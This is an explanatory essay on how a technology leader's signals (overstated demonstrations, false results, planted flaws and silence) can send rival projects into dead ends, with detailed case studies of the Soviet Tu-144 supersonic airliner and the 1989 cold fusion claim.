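# How a technology leader's signals can send followers into dead ends: mistakes, overstated demonstrations and deliberate deception

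## What followers learn from a leader, and how that can go wrong

Projects that compete to develop the same technology watch each other, and those that are behind have the most to gain from watching. A *leader* is the project that is ahead on a given technology at a given date. A *follower* is a project that trails it and draws on its results. A company may lead in engines and follow in electronics, and it may lose its lead within a year. A *signal* is anything a follower observes and learns from, such as a demonstration, a paper, a product on sale, a stolen document or the output of a rival's AI model. True signals save a follower a good deal of work, but misleading ones can steer it into a *dead end*, a line of work that cannot reach the goal or would take more money or effort than the goal is worth.

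### What a leader's results are worth

A follower learns from a leader's success that the goal is reachable, which it would otherwise have to bet on. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes an economic model by Choi of a two-stage race in which nobody knows at first how hard the first stage is. When one firm completes that stage, its rival always benefits, because the rival now has reason to think the stage is easy. This result depends on Choi's assumption that no firm can hide a success.

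A follower learns more from a published method, because it can copy the steps, and it can also avoid routes it knows the leader has abandoned. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, give the example of the Polymath Project, in which the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone to work on an unsolved problem on his blog. Twenty-seven people posted more than 800 comments and solved a generalised version in 37 days. Akcigit and Liu attribute the speed to participants not having to repeat each other's failed attempts.

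Drug development is one of the few industries where outsiders can measure this kind of learning, because they can see when each project starts and stops. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, followed clinical projects from 1997 to 2014, concentrating on phase II trials, usually the first major test of whether a drug works. When a competitor dropped a drug that used the same technology, the rate at which firms dropped their own projects rose by 23 per cent. When the competitor's drug was also aimed at the same disease market, the rate more than doubled. The failure of a rival drug for the same disease but with a different technology made no difference on average. So firms were reacting to evidence about their own technology, not simply to a competitor's failure. Krieger roughly estimates that without this learning firms would have run 3.7 per cent more quarters of phase II trials,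 and that it redirected more than two billion dollars of research spending. That money was not necessarily all saved, since some of the dropped drugs might have worked.

An invented case shows how much depends on the signal being true. The follower, a battery maker, wants to double the range of an electric car. It could try ceramic, glass or polymer, and each trial takes a year and $100 million. Only glass will work, but nobody at the firm knows that. Then the leader drives a prototype twice the usual distance on one charge, and the follower cancels its planned study of whether doubling the range is possible. If the leader also publishes a recipe for the glass, the follower saves up to two years of searching. If the leader only shuts its polymer laboratory, the follower rules out polymer and may save a year.

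Each of these signals can mislead a follower. It may see a prototype, skip its own study and order machines, not knowing that the prototype's battery died after twenty charges and the product is years away. It may lose a year on a ceramic recipe because the leader's chemists misread their instruments. Or it may rule out glass, the only route that works, when the leader closed its glass laboratory just to save on rent. This last error is probably the hardest to catch, because no experiment fails and nothing prompts anyone to look again.

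### From signal to harm

A misleading signal harms a follower only if the follower sees it, believes it, moves people and money because of it, and finds out late that it was misleading.

American military doctrine contains the first three links. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4*, a manual on deceiving an enemy, summarises them as "see, think, do". Planners ask whether the target sees the event, whether it concludes that what it saw is valid, and what it then does or refrains from doing. In the U.S. Marine Corps' *Deception* (2024), planners work through the sequence backwards, starting with the action they want from the enemy. Both manuals are for people who need an enemy to be wrong for a limited time. A research programme can stay wrong for years, so the date of discovery needs its own link.

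A leader's signal can be lost or distorted before a follower's engineers see it. A stolen document, for example, may pass through an intelligence service, a translator and a ministry first, and any of them can lose it or summarise it badly. Whether the follower believes a signal can depend on a *check*, a test of whether the signal is true, which the follower may run before or after acting on it. The U.S. Marine Corps warns its planners that changing what an enemy thinks is far harder than reinforcing it. If the same holds for engineers, a follower is most easily misled when a signal confirms what it already hoped.

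The follower must then act on what it has learned. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that the target of a deception "must act, not just think", and many followers will not act. Krieger found that drug projects in the final stage of trials responded less to every kind of news about competitors. Such inertia protects a follower from false signals but also keeps it from benefiting from true ones.

The battery maker that discovers within a week that the ceramic recipe is wrong has lost only a week. But corrections tend to spread more slowly than claims. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) describes firms that cannot see a rival's breakdown or its quiet exit from the race. They either leave late or carry on until they "win" a contest for something that was never going to work. Researchers have a similar problem because their peers often do not report negative results.

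### False results, overstated demonstrations and planted flaws

Two questions separate the kinds of misleading signal: is the claim true, and does the sender mean to mislead?

A *false result* is an untrue claim that the people making it believe. A *planted flaw* is an error that someone deliberately puts into a thing they expect a rival to copy. An *overstated demonstration* is a real event that suggests more readiness or value than the technology has. Every reported detail may be accurate, yet onlookers still draw the wrong conclusion. The sender may intend that or may simply be optimistic. The main historical cases are the Tu-144, a Soviet supersonic airliner whose first flight did not prove that it was a workable airliner; cold fusion, a false result that many laboratories tried to repeat; and the Farewell Dossier, a Cold War affair in which, by American accounts, the United States planted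 flawed technology for the Soviet Union to acquire.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, many philosophers also distinguish deceiving, which has to be intentional, from misleading, which is causing false beliefs with or without intent. *What Is Disinformation?* (Fallis, 2015) excludes honest mistakes, such as the *Chicago Tribune*'s headline announcing that Dewey had beaten Truman, from disinformation. It includes "true disinformation", which is close to a deliberately overstated demonstration.

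Whether the leader intended to mislead matters to the follower, even if it loses a year either way. Fallis points out that the clues that someone is lying are likely to differ from the clues that they don't know what they are talking about. Repeating an experiment is a good way to expose a false result, but it works less well against a planted flaw if whoever planted it considered which tests the follower would run. A planted flaw also puts the follower further behind, because the leader knows where the flaw is and avoids it. A leader that believes its own false result may enter the same dead end, in which case the gap between the two projects doesn't grow.

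### Silence

A leader that only withholds what it knows sends no misleading signal. The U.S. Marine Corps treats concealing facts as the passive part of a deception and presenting fiction as the active part, and a leader can easily do the first without the second.

Silence can still do a follower serious harm. In Akcigit and Liu's model, two firms start on a risky line of research that may yield a large prize or turn out to be a dead end. Either can switch to a safe line with a smaller but certain prize. The risky line is the better bet at first, because its prize multiplied by the probability that it is sound exceeds the safe prize. Each firm can see a rival's success, because the winner patents or publishes it, but not a rival's dead end or which line the rival is working on. So when one firm hits a dead end and quietly switches to the safe line, its competitor keeps working on the risky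 line without knowing that it will fail.

In the model, a firm can also make the opposite error and abandon a risky line that would have succeeded, because it has found nothing itself and has seen no patent from its rival. When this happens, the less productive firm always leaves first. Both firms strictly prefer to hide a dead end if the safe line has any value, however small. If the safe line is worth nothing, hiding brings no advantage.

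The line between silence and deception is not clear. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for eight years, and Akcigit and Liu recount that he published one of his old papers every six months so that colleagues would not notice where his research was going. Even if every paper was sound, the pattern of publication would still mislead his colleagues. Joseph Ellin, in the passage reproduced in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts even deliberate withholding as deception if it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion. That definition is too broad to be much use for studying rivals, because Akcigit and Liu describe competing firms as ordinarily keeping their dead ends secret.

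Silence is a good baseline for measuring the harm a deception causes, because a leader that publishes a false ceramic recipe could just as easily have published nothing. The deception caused only the harm beyond what silence would have done.

### Wasted resources and added delay

The U.S. Marine Corps lists causing delay and causing an enemy to misallocate people, money and materiel as separate objectives. People discussing technology races often conflate the two. *Added delay* is the extra time a follower needs to reach the goal because a signal misled it. *Wasted resources* are what it spent on the wrong thing. Either can be large while the other is small.

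In the battery example, the firm can fund only one team at a time and doesn't know which of the three materials to try first. On average, it finds that glass works after two years. If a false recipe leads it to try ceramic first, the average rises to two and a half years. The firm spends a year on ceramic, but the added delay is only half a year because there was an even chance that it would have tried ceramic before glass anyway. A false report that glass doesn't work causes a longer delay. The firm tries both other materials first, so if it returns to glass at all, it needs three years, a full year more than the average without the report.

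If the firm has enough money to run three teams at once, it gets its answer in one year without any signal. Suppose it believes the ceramic recipe and builds a $400 million ceramic factory, but keeps the other two teams running. The factory is useless, but the glass team finishes on the same day it would have anyway, so the firm wastes $400 million and loses no time. For a follower this rich, the dangerous signal is one that persuades it to close the glass team. The factory could also cause a delay by using up the glass team's budget or taking its best chemists, but someone has to show that this happened, because a large loss on a dead end doesn't prove there was a delay.

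Which measure matters more depends on the goal of the race. Added delay matters more if the goal is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, because the leader needs time alone at the front to turn its lead into dominance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition requires advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted by Sytsma (2026) in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND. A follower that wasted billions but arrives in the same month as the leader can still contest its position, while one that spent carefully but arrives two years later may be unable to.

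How much a given delay helps the leader is disputed. Past leads have tended to erode. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the post that accompanies Sytsma's report, cites Britain's machinery monopoly and American dominance in semiconductors, and adds that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 seemed to confirm the pattern for AI in January 2025. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues by analogy to historical cases that a leading AI project could pull away even if progress is gradual, though he describes this as, at best, one argument among many.

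Sytsma tries to find the conditions under which each side would be right by simulating two economic blocs under a wide range of assumptions. Two patterns recur. In one, imitation and the spread of technology close the gap. In the other, better AI leads to wider use, which brings learning and income that help make AI better still, so even a modest early lead compounds. Half a year of added delay probably gives the leader about half a year if the gap is closing, but it could decide the outcome if the lead is compounding. Waste also matters more in the second case, because the follower can't reinvest money lost to a dead end.

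Sytsma's idealised model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, and he does not offer its results as forecasts. In the model, a follower's countermeasures work much better while its gap with the leader is small. A follower that discovers an error late has lost the time it spent on the error, and it also has to start catching up when the gap is wider and countermeasures are less effective.

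## The Tu-144: a first flight that did not prove an airliner

The Tupolev Tu-144 was the first supersonic airliner to fly, and it cruised at about twice the speed of sound. Its rival was Concorde, built jointly by Britain and France. According to the BBC's *The Tu-144 story* (2017), the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev heard in 1960 that the two countries were studying such an aircraft. In 1962 they signed an agreement to build it. Klein (2016) writes in *The Cold War Race to Build the Concorde* that Khrushchev had secretly ordered his own engineers to build one some months before that. A Soviet government decree of July 1963 set the first flight for 1968, and Tupolev's design bureau met the deadline with hours to spare.

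| | Tu-144 | Concorde |
|---|---|---|
| First flight | 31 December 1968 | 2 March 1969 |
| First supersonic flight | 5 June 1969 | 1 October 1969 |
| Mach 2 reached | 26 May 1970 | 4 November 1970 |
| First commercial service | 26 December 1975 (mail and freight) | January 1976 (passengers) |
| First passengers | 1 November 1977 | January 1976 |
| Last passengers | 1 June 1978 | 2003 |

The Tu-144 was ahead of Concorde at every stage of flight testing, and it carried mail a few weeks before Concorde carried passengers. But its passenger service started almost two years after Concorde's and lasted seven months. The Soviet government cancelled the programme in July 1983.

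### A follower that flew first

The Soviet Union flew a supersonic airliner first, but it was a follower in most of what makes such an aircraft useful. Klein describes it as years behind in engine and aviation technology. David Kaminski-Morrow, an aviation journalist, told the BBC that the space race was partly to blame because it drew Soviet engineers towards rockets and away from supersonic bombers. Tupolev therefore had no bomber to adapt. He had to design an unusually complex aircraft from scratch and make it comfortable and economical, which Soviet designers had seldom needed to worry about. Alexander Poukhov, one of the Tu-144's design engineers, estimated in 1998 that the project had been 10 to 15 years beyond the country's abilities.

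The Soviet Union did lead the West in working titanium, and a Boeing veteran recalls in Air & Space's *The Titanium Gambit* that it was far ahead. The veteran also recalls that Boeing agreed, at the State Department's request, to meet Soviet representatives in Paris. Boeing was then planning its own supersonic airliner and doubted that it could make a whole titanium fuselage at an acceptable cost.

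The Soviet Union, the follower, flew first mainly because it was willing to fly before its aircraft was ready. Concorde's builders had planned a first flight for February 1968 but postponed it several times to fix problems and test components more thoroughly. Tupolev's team often worked 48-hour shifts, according to The New World's *The rise and fall of Concordski*. The Soviet authorities also announced nothing in advance, so that they could deny the flight had taken place if it failed. If they hid failures this way, rivals would have seen only the successes, as in Akcigit and Liu's model.

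### What the first flight left unproved

The first flight lasted 38 minutes. It showed that the aircraft could take off, fly and land, but an airliner also has to carry passengers long distances, reliably and at an acceptable cost.

Range was the biggest problem. Earlier Soviet studies had concluded that a supersonic airliner's specific fuel consumption at cruising speed could be at most 1.2 kilograms of fuel per hour for each kilogram of thrust. The only suitable engine ready in time, the Kuznetsov NK-144, burned 1.58. It also had to keep its afterburner lit throughout the cruise. An afterburner adds thrust by spraying extra fuel into the hot exhaust, but it wastes fuel. Concorde needed its afterburners for take-off but not for supersonic cruise.

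A standard formula, the Breguet equation, shows what this costs:

range = (speed × lift-to-drag ratio ÷ specific fuel consumption) × ln(weight at start of cruise ÷ weight at end)

Other things being equal, range is inversely proportional to fuel consumption. An aircraft whose engines burn 1.58 instead of 1.2 can fly only about three-quarters as far. The revised engine on the first production aircraft burned 1.81 at Mach 2, which leaves about two-thirds of the range. Jock Lowe, a former Concorde pilot, told the BBC that the Tu-144 was also slightly less aerodynamic than Concorde, which lowers the lift-to-drag ratio and shortens the range further. With the early engine, the Tu-144 could fly about 2,500 kilometres, against Concorde's 6,470, so it could not have crossed the Atlantic.

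The designers already knew all this. Work on an engine without an afterburner, the Kolesov RD-36-51, began in 1964, more than four years before the first flight. It eventually reached 1.22 and raised the range to 5,330 kilometres, but Aeroflot, the state airline, did not put aircraft with this engine into service until June 1979, and then only for freight.

Noise was another problem that no test pilot could settle in a prototype without passengers. The Tu-144's cabin averaged at least 90 to 95 decibels, and passengers wrote notes to each other because they could not hold a conversation. The noise came partly from the engines and partly from the air conditioning, which had to be powerful because air friction heated the aircraft's skin. Concorde used its own fuel to absorb much of that heat, so it needed less powerful air conditioners.

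Concorde also had a computer that constantly adjusted the shape of its air intakes to suit the engines. In 1977, more than eight years after the Tu-144's first flight, Tupolev tried to buy engine-management computers of the kind Concorde used. The British refused because they feared the Soviet air force would put them on bombers.

The Tu-144s that later carried Aeroflot's passengers differed in design from the prototype that flew in 1968. Soviet engineers had modified a MiG-21 fighter to test the prototype's wing, but it flew too late to influence the prototype. Its flights led them to design a completely new wing for the production aircraft, with a different outline and more curvature. They also lengthened the fuselage, moved the engines further apart and added *canards*, small retractable wings behind the cockpit that gave extra lift at low speed.

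Tests of the structure came later still, in 1976, when a production airframe cracked in a laboratory at 70 per cent of the flight load it was supposed to withstand. The builders had machined large parts from single slabs of metal, some more than 19 metres long, and missed defects in the raw material. Once a crack began at one of these defects, nothing in the structure stopped it from running for many metres.

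The Tu-144 prototype logged 180 hours of test flying. By the end of the official acceptance tests, the total for all Tu-144s was 1,509 hours, and trials with Aeroflot added another 835 before the aircraft carried passengers. The figure usually given for Concorde is about 5,000 hours, roughly twice the Tu-144's total. The Soviet aviation register issued the Tu-144's type certificate three days before its first passenger flight.

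That service consisted of 102 commercial flights, all between Moscow and Alma-Ata in Kazakhstan, of which only 55 carried passengers, according to the BBC and The New World. CNN gives 55 *return* flights, which would be 110 flights and can't be right if the total was 102. The New World puts the average load at 58 passengers, or about 3,200 passenger journeys in all, and says Aeroflot kept it low partly to limit deaths if an aircraft crashed. The New World also counts more than 226 faults, 80 of them in the air. The aircraft flew for only 181 hours in this period, so there was more than one fault per flying hour. Aleksey Tupolev, the chief designer, had to inspect the aircraft in person before each departure from Moscow.

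### The 1973 crash

On 3 June 1973, during a display at the Paris Air Show, a production Tu-144 climbed steeply, levelled off violently, went into a dive and broke up. The crash killed all six crew members and eight people on the ground.

The cause of the crash is still disputed. According to the narrator of *Supersonic Spies*, a documentary in the American television series NOVA that is partly transcribed in Bell (1999), the French and Soviet governments issued a short statement a year later saying that they could not determine the cause. But Klein and The New World write that the official explanation was pilot error. In the documentary, the French accident investigator Jean Forestier confirms that nobody had warned the Soviet crew about a French Mirage fighter flying nearby. The narrator concludes that the pilot dived to avoid it. Ilya Grinberg, an engineering professor who studies Soviet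 aviation, rejected this theory in comments to CNN. He thinks the pilots were trying to outdo Concorde's display and strained the aircraft beyond its limits.

Some of the aircraft's specialists disagreed with him about the strain. Vadim Razumikhin wrote that the load was below the design limit when the aircraft broke up, and the alloy expert Iosif Fridlyander blamed defects in the structure. Their account fits what the laboratory found three years later. If they were right, nobody had discovered how weak the aircraft was, even though it had made a successful first flight, gone supersonic and appeared at an air show. CNN and The New World both say the crash delayed the programme by four years.

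### Whom the flight misled

Concorde's makers were the obvious people to be misled, since they were in a direct race with the Tu-144. Klein reports that photographs of the first flight shocked Concorde's designers, who saw an aircraft remarkably like their own. When the Tu-144 came to the Paris Air Show in 1971, its competitors conceded, according to CNN, that it was "quieter and cleaner" than Concorde. They may have meant the noise and smoke outside, because the cabin was later found to be so loud that passengers had to pass notes to communicate.

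Lowe remembers a much cooler reaction. He told the BBC that the Concorde side looked at the aircraft and knew it would not be a competitor by the time it entered service. But he was a pilot, not one of the designers, and he was speaking decades after the Tu-144 had failed. His recollection is hard to reconcile with the compliment from 1971, which is the older evidence.

Whatever they thought, there is little sign that they acted on it. The Tu-144 first flew about two months before Concorde, which left no time to change Concorde's design. Concorde's schedule then slipped. The British prototype was due to go supersonic around May 1970, but its team moved the date to July, and it did so in August. Panicked managers would probably have tried to bring dates forward. Some may have wanted to and been stopped by technical problems, but even then the Soviet flight had no visible effect on when Concorde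 flew.

The flight could also have pushed the United States into an expensive mistake. Boeing was developing the 2707, a supersonic airliner that was supposed to be larger and faster than either rival. Supporters may well have used the Soviet aircraft to argue for more spending, but Congress ended the funding in 1971. By then the Tu-144 had been flying for more than two years and had passed Mach 2. Klein attributes the American projects' troubles to their cost and to environmental objections. The first flight may have had some influence on the debate, but if legislators had taken it as proof that America was losing a valuable race, they would probably have kept funding the 2707.

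The first flight misled the Soviet Union's own planners most. They had set a date for the aircraft to fly, and when it flew they treated the programme as a success that only needed to be finished. The government timed the start of passenger service for the 60th anniversary of the Communist revolution, whether or not the aircraft was ready. Howard Moon, in his history of the project, *Soviet SST*, blames the leadership for using the project as a political weapon against the West.

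People lower in the hierarchy seem to have understood the aircraft better. Vasily Reshetnikov, who commanded the Soviet long-range bomber force, recalled his dismay when Tupolev tried in 1972 to sell the military an aircraft that was unreliable and used too much fuel. The BBC reports that Aeroflot left the Tu-144 out of its plan for 1976 to 1982. After service began, the airline flew the plane once a week, although eight certified aircraft were available.

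Leaders may not have been misled in the last years of the programme. Those who put passengers aboard in 1977 had access to the 1976 laboratory results and to years of complaints. Some probably cared more about prestige than transport. If being first was the goal, they had achieved it by New Year's Eve 1968, and the mistake was to continue as if the country also had a working airliner. The first flight made that mistake easier because it gave leaders a public triumph years before anyone had tested whether the aircraft could serve as an airliner.

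### Stolen drawings and the story of false data

The Soviet Union was following Concorde as well as racing it, and it stole some of what it learned. Sergei Pavlov ran Aeroflot's Paris office and, according to Klein, recruited French Communists and paid informants to get into Concorde's Toulouse factory. French counter-intelligence arrested him in February 1965 with drawings of the landing gear and brakes, and France expelled him. The thefts continued. Klein cites a declassified CIA report on two Czechoslovak priests who helped smuggle microfilm in toothpaste tubes. In 1977 the French arrested another agent, Serge Fabiew, after decoding messages in which Moscow congratulated him on obtaining the complete plans of Concorde.

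The British cases are less clear. Lawson's *The Concorde spy who sold secrets to Russia* describes James Doyle, an aircraft electrician who said on television in 1971 that he had sold the Soviets details of Concorde's electronics. The Attorney General decided that a prosecution was unlikely to succeed on the evidence, and it is still uncertain whether Doyle handed anything over.

Soviet intelligence recruited an aeronautical engineer known as "Agent Ace" in 1967. He was revealed in 1999 through papers that Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB officer, had smuggled out of Russia. *Professor Unmasks Russian Spy Who Stole the Secrets of Concorde* (Farber, 2023) reports that Calder Walton of Harvard identified Ace from Mitrokhin's archive, and that Ace passed on 90,000 pages, including designs for Concorde's engines, in the 1970s. If that date is right, his documents can't have helped the Tu-144 fly before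 Concorde, although they may have helped with the production aircraft. Slashdot's *How the Concorde Plans Were Secretly Given To the Russians* lists two other airliners among his subjects, the Super VC-10 and the Lockheed L-1011.

Klein credits the spy ring with letting the Soviets catch up and fly first, but the engineering evidence suggests it played a smaller role. Kaminski-Morrow sees Concorde's influence in the missing horizontal tail, a radical departure for Soviet designers, but also notes the different engine layout. Grinberg accepts that seeing Concorde's outline could have shaped some early decisions but denies that the design as a whole came from espionage. Lowe told The New World that nobody needed to copy the delta wing, because no other shape would have worked. These judgements don't rule out the theft of smaller things. Hackaday's *Cold War Spying and the Questionable Use of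 Smuggled Blueprints* (2023) argues that Tupolev's engineers were already overburdened and that adapting another aircraft's parts to their own design would have been extra work, which is probably the best argument for a limited effect.

The brakes support this view. The BBC names them as one of the two main areas where the Tu-144 lagged. Concorde had some of the first carbon brakes, which could survive the heat of stopping a fast, heavy aircraft. The Soviets could not reproduce them, and the Tu-144 used parachutes to slow down. The French seized the drawings of Concorde's brakes that Pavlov was carrying, but even a complete set would not have told Soviet factories how to make the carbon material. Soviet officials may have understood this. In 1973, according to the CIA's *The Farewell Dossier*, they proposed to buy 50 Lockheed transports if the company would build and equip an "aircraft city"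 in the Soviet Union.

In a more dramatic story, Britain or France fed the Soviets false data about Concorde. The story dates back at least to the early 1980s, when a former spy said, in connection with an October 1981 BBC *Newsnight* programme on Soviet interest in Concorde, that the Soviets may have received incorrect information and that this may have contributed to the Paris crash. In later versions on the internet, the two governments knowingly passed disinformation through spies they had detected, to delay the Soviet project.

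The former spy's version is a hesitant recollection, and the bolder version is a rumour. Neither is documented, and the story lacks even insider accounts like those Americans gave of the planted technology in the Farewell Dossier. The French could have planted a flaw, since they knew about Pavlov's network before they arrested him. But that is weak evidence that they did, and a planted flaw would have to show up somewhere in the aircraft.

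The Tu-144's known faults have simpler explanations. Soviet engineers knew from their own studies that the engine burned too much fuel, but used it because nothing better was ready. The cracks came from the way Soviet factories made large parts. The most interesting candidate is the air intakes, which were twice as long as Concorde's. Jean Rech of Sud Aviation, a French company that helped build Concorde, said the Soviet designers wrongly believed they needed the length to smooth out the airflow. Someone could have planted that belief, but the designers more likely reached it themselves by mistake, and an accurate stolen drawing of Concorde's intake would have helped them.

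### Concorde as a model

The decision by two rich countries to build Concorde may have been enough to mislead the Soviet Union, without any false data. According to Lowe, the industry had assumed until then that faster airliners would be more successful. A follower who shared that assumption would study how Concorde worked without asking whether anyone should build such an aircraft.

Concorde met its technical goals and flew for more than 25 years, but it failed as a business. In 1967 its backers projected 200 aircraft, but they built only 20. The British and French governments never recovered the billions they had put in. Only Air France and British Airways, both state-owned, took up their orders. Fuel prices had risen sharply by the time Concorde entered service, and objections to the sonic boom meant it could fly supersonic only over the sea.

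Soviet planners had their own reasons to expect better. The Soviet Union had very long domestic routes over thinly populated land, where few people would complain about a sonic boom, and the planners estimated that about 20 aircraft would cover Aeroflot's needs. But the SFO Museum (2021) notes that the Tu-144 was costly to run compared with newer subsonic airliners, and that few people in the country would pay for supersonic travel. Grinberg told CNN that there was no real need for it. A perfect copy of Concorde would have been quieter and more reliable than the Tu-144, but Aeroflot would still have struggled to find a use for it.

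As a commercial project, the supersonic airliner was close to a dead end for both sides. Concorde's makers believed in the market and lost their own money on it, so their mistake gave them no lead over the Soviets. The United States got out earlier because of cost and noise, which later limited Concorde too. Boeing lost the 2707, but it already had the 747, which carried more people further for less money and was established with the airlines before Concorde or the Tu-144 carried a paying passenger.

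## Cold fusion: a false result that many laboratories tried to repeat

On 23 March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a glass cell at room temperature. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases millions of times more energy per reaction than burning does. It powers the sun at temperatures of millions of degrees, which physicists had spent about three decades trying to recreate on earth. Fleischmann and Pons had passed an electric current between two metal electrodes through *heavy water*, which contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron. They said their palladium electrode gave off more heat than the electricity could account for.

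Cold fusion was a false result, unlike the Tu-144's flight, which was real even though people drew the wrong conclusions from it. Fleischmann and Pons believed in their result, but most physicists have concluded that no fusion took place. For a few weeks Utah looked like the leader in energy research, and laboratories around the world began copying the experiment, which they could assemble in a day.

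### How to measure the heat

When current flows through heavy water, oxygen bubbles off at one electrode and deuterium collects at the other. Palladium absorbs large amounts of deuterium, and researchers hoped the nuclei inside the metal would be close enough to fuse. The Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), the report of a panel that advised the US Department of Energy, puts the closest spacing in palladium at about 0.17 nanometres, compared with 0.074 nanometres in ordinary deuterium gas, which does not fuse.

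Measuring excess heat is a matter of accounting. The electrical power going in is the voltage times the current. Part of it, 1.53 volts times the current, splits the heavy water and leaves the cell as chemical energy in the gases. The rest should turn into heat. For a cell that lets its gases escape, therefore:

excess heat = measured heat − (voltage − 1.53) × current

A cell running at 4 volts and 1 ampere draws 4 watts, of which 2.47 should appear as heat. An experimenter who measures 3 watts of heat has an apparent excess of 0.53. But the formula assumes that all the gas escapes unreacted. If a third of it recombines into heavy water inside the cell, that releases 0.51 watts of heat, which is nearly the whole excess. The panel found that most claimed excesses were well below the 1.53-volt term, so this assumption mattered a great deal. Closed cells are designed to recombine all the gas,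 so they don't need the assumption. Most experimenters who used them properly found no excess heat.

Temperature measurements can also be misleading. Fleischmann and Pons used what amounts to a leaky thermos flask in a water bath, and relied on gas bubbles to stir the liquid. If you know how fast heat leaks out, you can calculate the heat the cell produces from the temperature difference between the cell and the bath. *Quest for Fusion* (1989), an account in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, reports that a Caltech team built a similar cell with thermometers in several places and found that the temperature varied inside it. A small error in temperature causes a large error in the calculated heat. When the panel visited laboratories, it also found calibrations that drifted over time.

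Most groups measured power, not the total energy over a whole run. A cell that stores energy for a week and releases it in an hour looks like an energy source during that hour.

According to the panel's summary, Fleischmann and Pons reported excess heat of 5 to 111 per cent in nine cells. The summary lists no control experiments, such as an identical cell filled with ordinary water. Physics Today (1989) reported that the heat ratios rose well above 100 per cent under only one of their methods of calculation. Nathan Lewis's group at Caltech worked backwards from the published paper and concluded that all the very large heat outputs were calculated rather than measured.

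### One watt and a trillion neutrons

Fusion should have been much easier to detect than a little extra heat. Two deuterium nuclei (D) normally fuse in one of two ways, which occur about equally often:

D + D → helium-3 + neutron, releasing 3.27 MeV

D + D → tritium + proton, releasing 4.03 MeV

An MeV, a million electron volts, is 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules, so the average reaction releases 3.65 MeV, or about 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules. One watt is one joule per second. To produce it, a cell needs

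1 ÷ (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² reactions per second.

Half of these reactions release a neutron, so together they produce nearly a trillion neutrons every second. Fleischmann and Pons reported a billion times fewer neutrons than fusion would have released in producing their heat.

Laboratories could make this check without the Utah recipe, because heat from ordinary deuterium fusion had to come with neutrons however the palladium was prepared. A neutron counter wasn't strictly necessary either, since a one-watt cell would have given anyone working beside it a fatal dose of radiation within hours. Fleischmann and Pons were still alive, and the Caltech physicist Charles Barnes took some comfort from that.

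The calculation rules out ordinary fusion as the source of the heat, but not every conceivable source. Deuterium can also fuse into helium-4 and a gamma ray, releasing almost 24 MeV, though this happens about ten million times less often. Many defenders of cold fusion propose that palladium somehow favours this reaction and absorbs the energy without letting the gamma ray out. The panel pointed out that this requires two separate surprises, because fusion has to happen at room temperature, at a rate 40 to 50 orders of magnitude above what theory allows, and its products also have to change.

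### Why the announcement was early and vague

Fleischmann and Pons had a rival, Steven Jones of nearby Brigham Young University, who was finding small numbers of neutrons in similar cells. The two groups had agreed to submit their papers together on 24 March, but Utah held its press conference the day before. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) quotes the Caltech physicist David Goodstein, who wrote that Fleischmann and Pons feared Jones would scoop them and that their administration encouraged them. Patents were also at stake.

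Jones claimed a much smaller effect than Pons and Fleischmann did. He later said that if his effect were a dollar, theirs would be the national debt. He had detected neutrons but no heat, and there were about a trillion times too few neutrons for the heat to be measurable.

Fleischmann and Pons published a short paper in April that only partly described the apparatus. Messinger and colleagues say it omitted or left unclear how to prepare the palladium, load it with deuterium and calibrate the cell. They defend further research, and some of them work in the field. Peter Hagelstein of MIT told them that the best early description was probably the patent application. The application became public about a year after the announcement and still lacked the detail needed for a replication.

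Other laboratories had to guess how the experiment was done. Two of Lewis's researchers at Caltech set up their first cell the day after the press conference, using a newspaper story that didn't name the substance dissolved in the heavy water. They wrongly tried perchloric acid, then lithium perchlorate. About a week later they learned from a much-faxed copy of the paper that it was lithium deuteroxide. Then they learned that thicker electrodes worked better and looked for thicker palladium, which had almost sold out across the country. A student inferred from Fleischmann's old papers that the metal needed baking first. On 19 April they heard a rumour that the palladium had to be cast and spent the night melting it in a geologist's furnace, although Fleischmann and Pons had used ordinary extruded wire.

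Each new detail, true or false, seemed to make all the earlier negative results worthless. The panel wrote in the preamble to its conclusions that people could discount any good experiment that failed to find cold fusion "as merely not working for unknown reasons". A complete recipe published in March would have removed most of these excuses. Laboratories could then probably have settled the matter sooner, though it would still have taken time because some runs lasted weeks.

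Researchers at Caltech got out of this loop by examining the original claim instead of trying to work out the recipe. They reanalysed the published heat figures and copied the Utah cell from newspaper photographs, using Pons's finger for scale. Researchers at MIT showed that the gamma-ray signal Fleischmann and Pons had offered as evidence of fusion was an artefact.

### The attempts to repeat it

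The best-known negative results came from Caltech, MIT and Harwell, Britain's nuclear research laboratory. Fleischmann had been a consultant at Harwell and advised its team, so the team did not have to rely on newspaper reports of the experiment.

| Laboratory | Cells used to measure heat | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 5 cells with palladium rods; ordinary-water controls | one set of cells over 450 hours | no excess heat, neutrons, gamma rays, tritium or helium |
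| MIT | palladium rods; ordinary-water controls | over 200 hours | no excess heat, neutrons or tritium |
| Harwell | 11 cells with palladium in several forms; 14 control cells | up to 33 days | no excess heat, neutrons, gamma rays or tritium |

Positive claims had come first. On 10 April a team at Georgia Tech announced that it had detected neutrons, the strongest confirmation so far. Three days later the team withdrew the claim because its detector gave false counts when it warmed up. On 10 April Charles Martin's group at Texas A&M announced excess heat, but the panel later listed it among the groups that had found none. Lewis and Barnes spent hours on the telephone with other hopeful experimenters, going through their experiments, and traced more than one supposed discovery to a heat-sensitive detector or to helium from the laboratory air.

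In the late 1920s the German chemists Friedrich Paneth and Kurt Peters had already reported that palladium turned hydrogen into helium, but they then acknowledged that the helium had come from the air.

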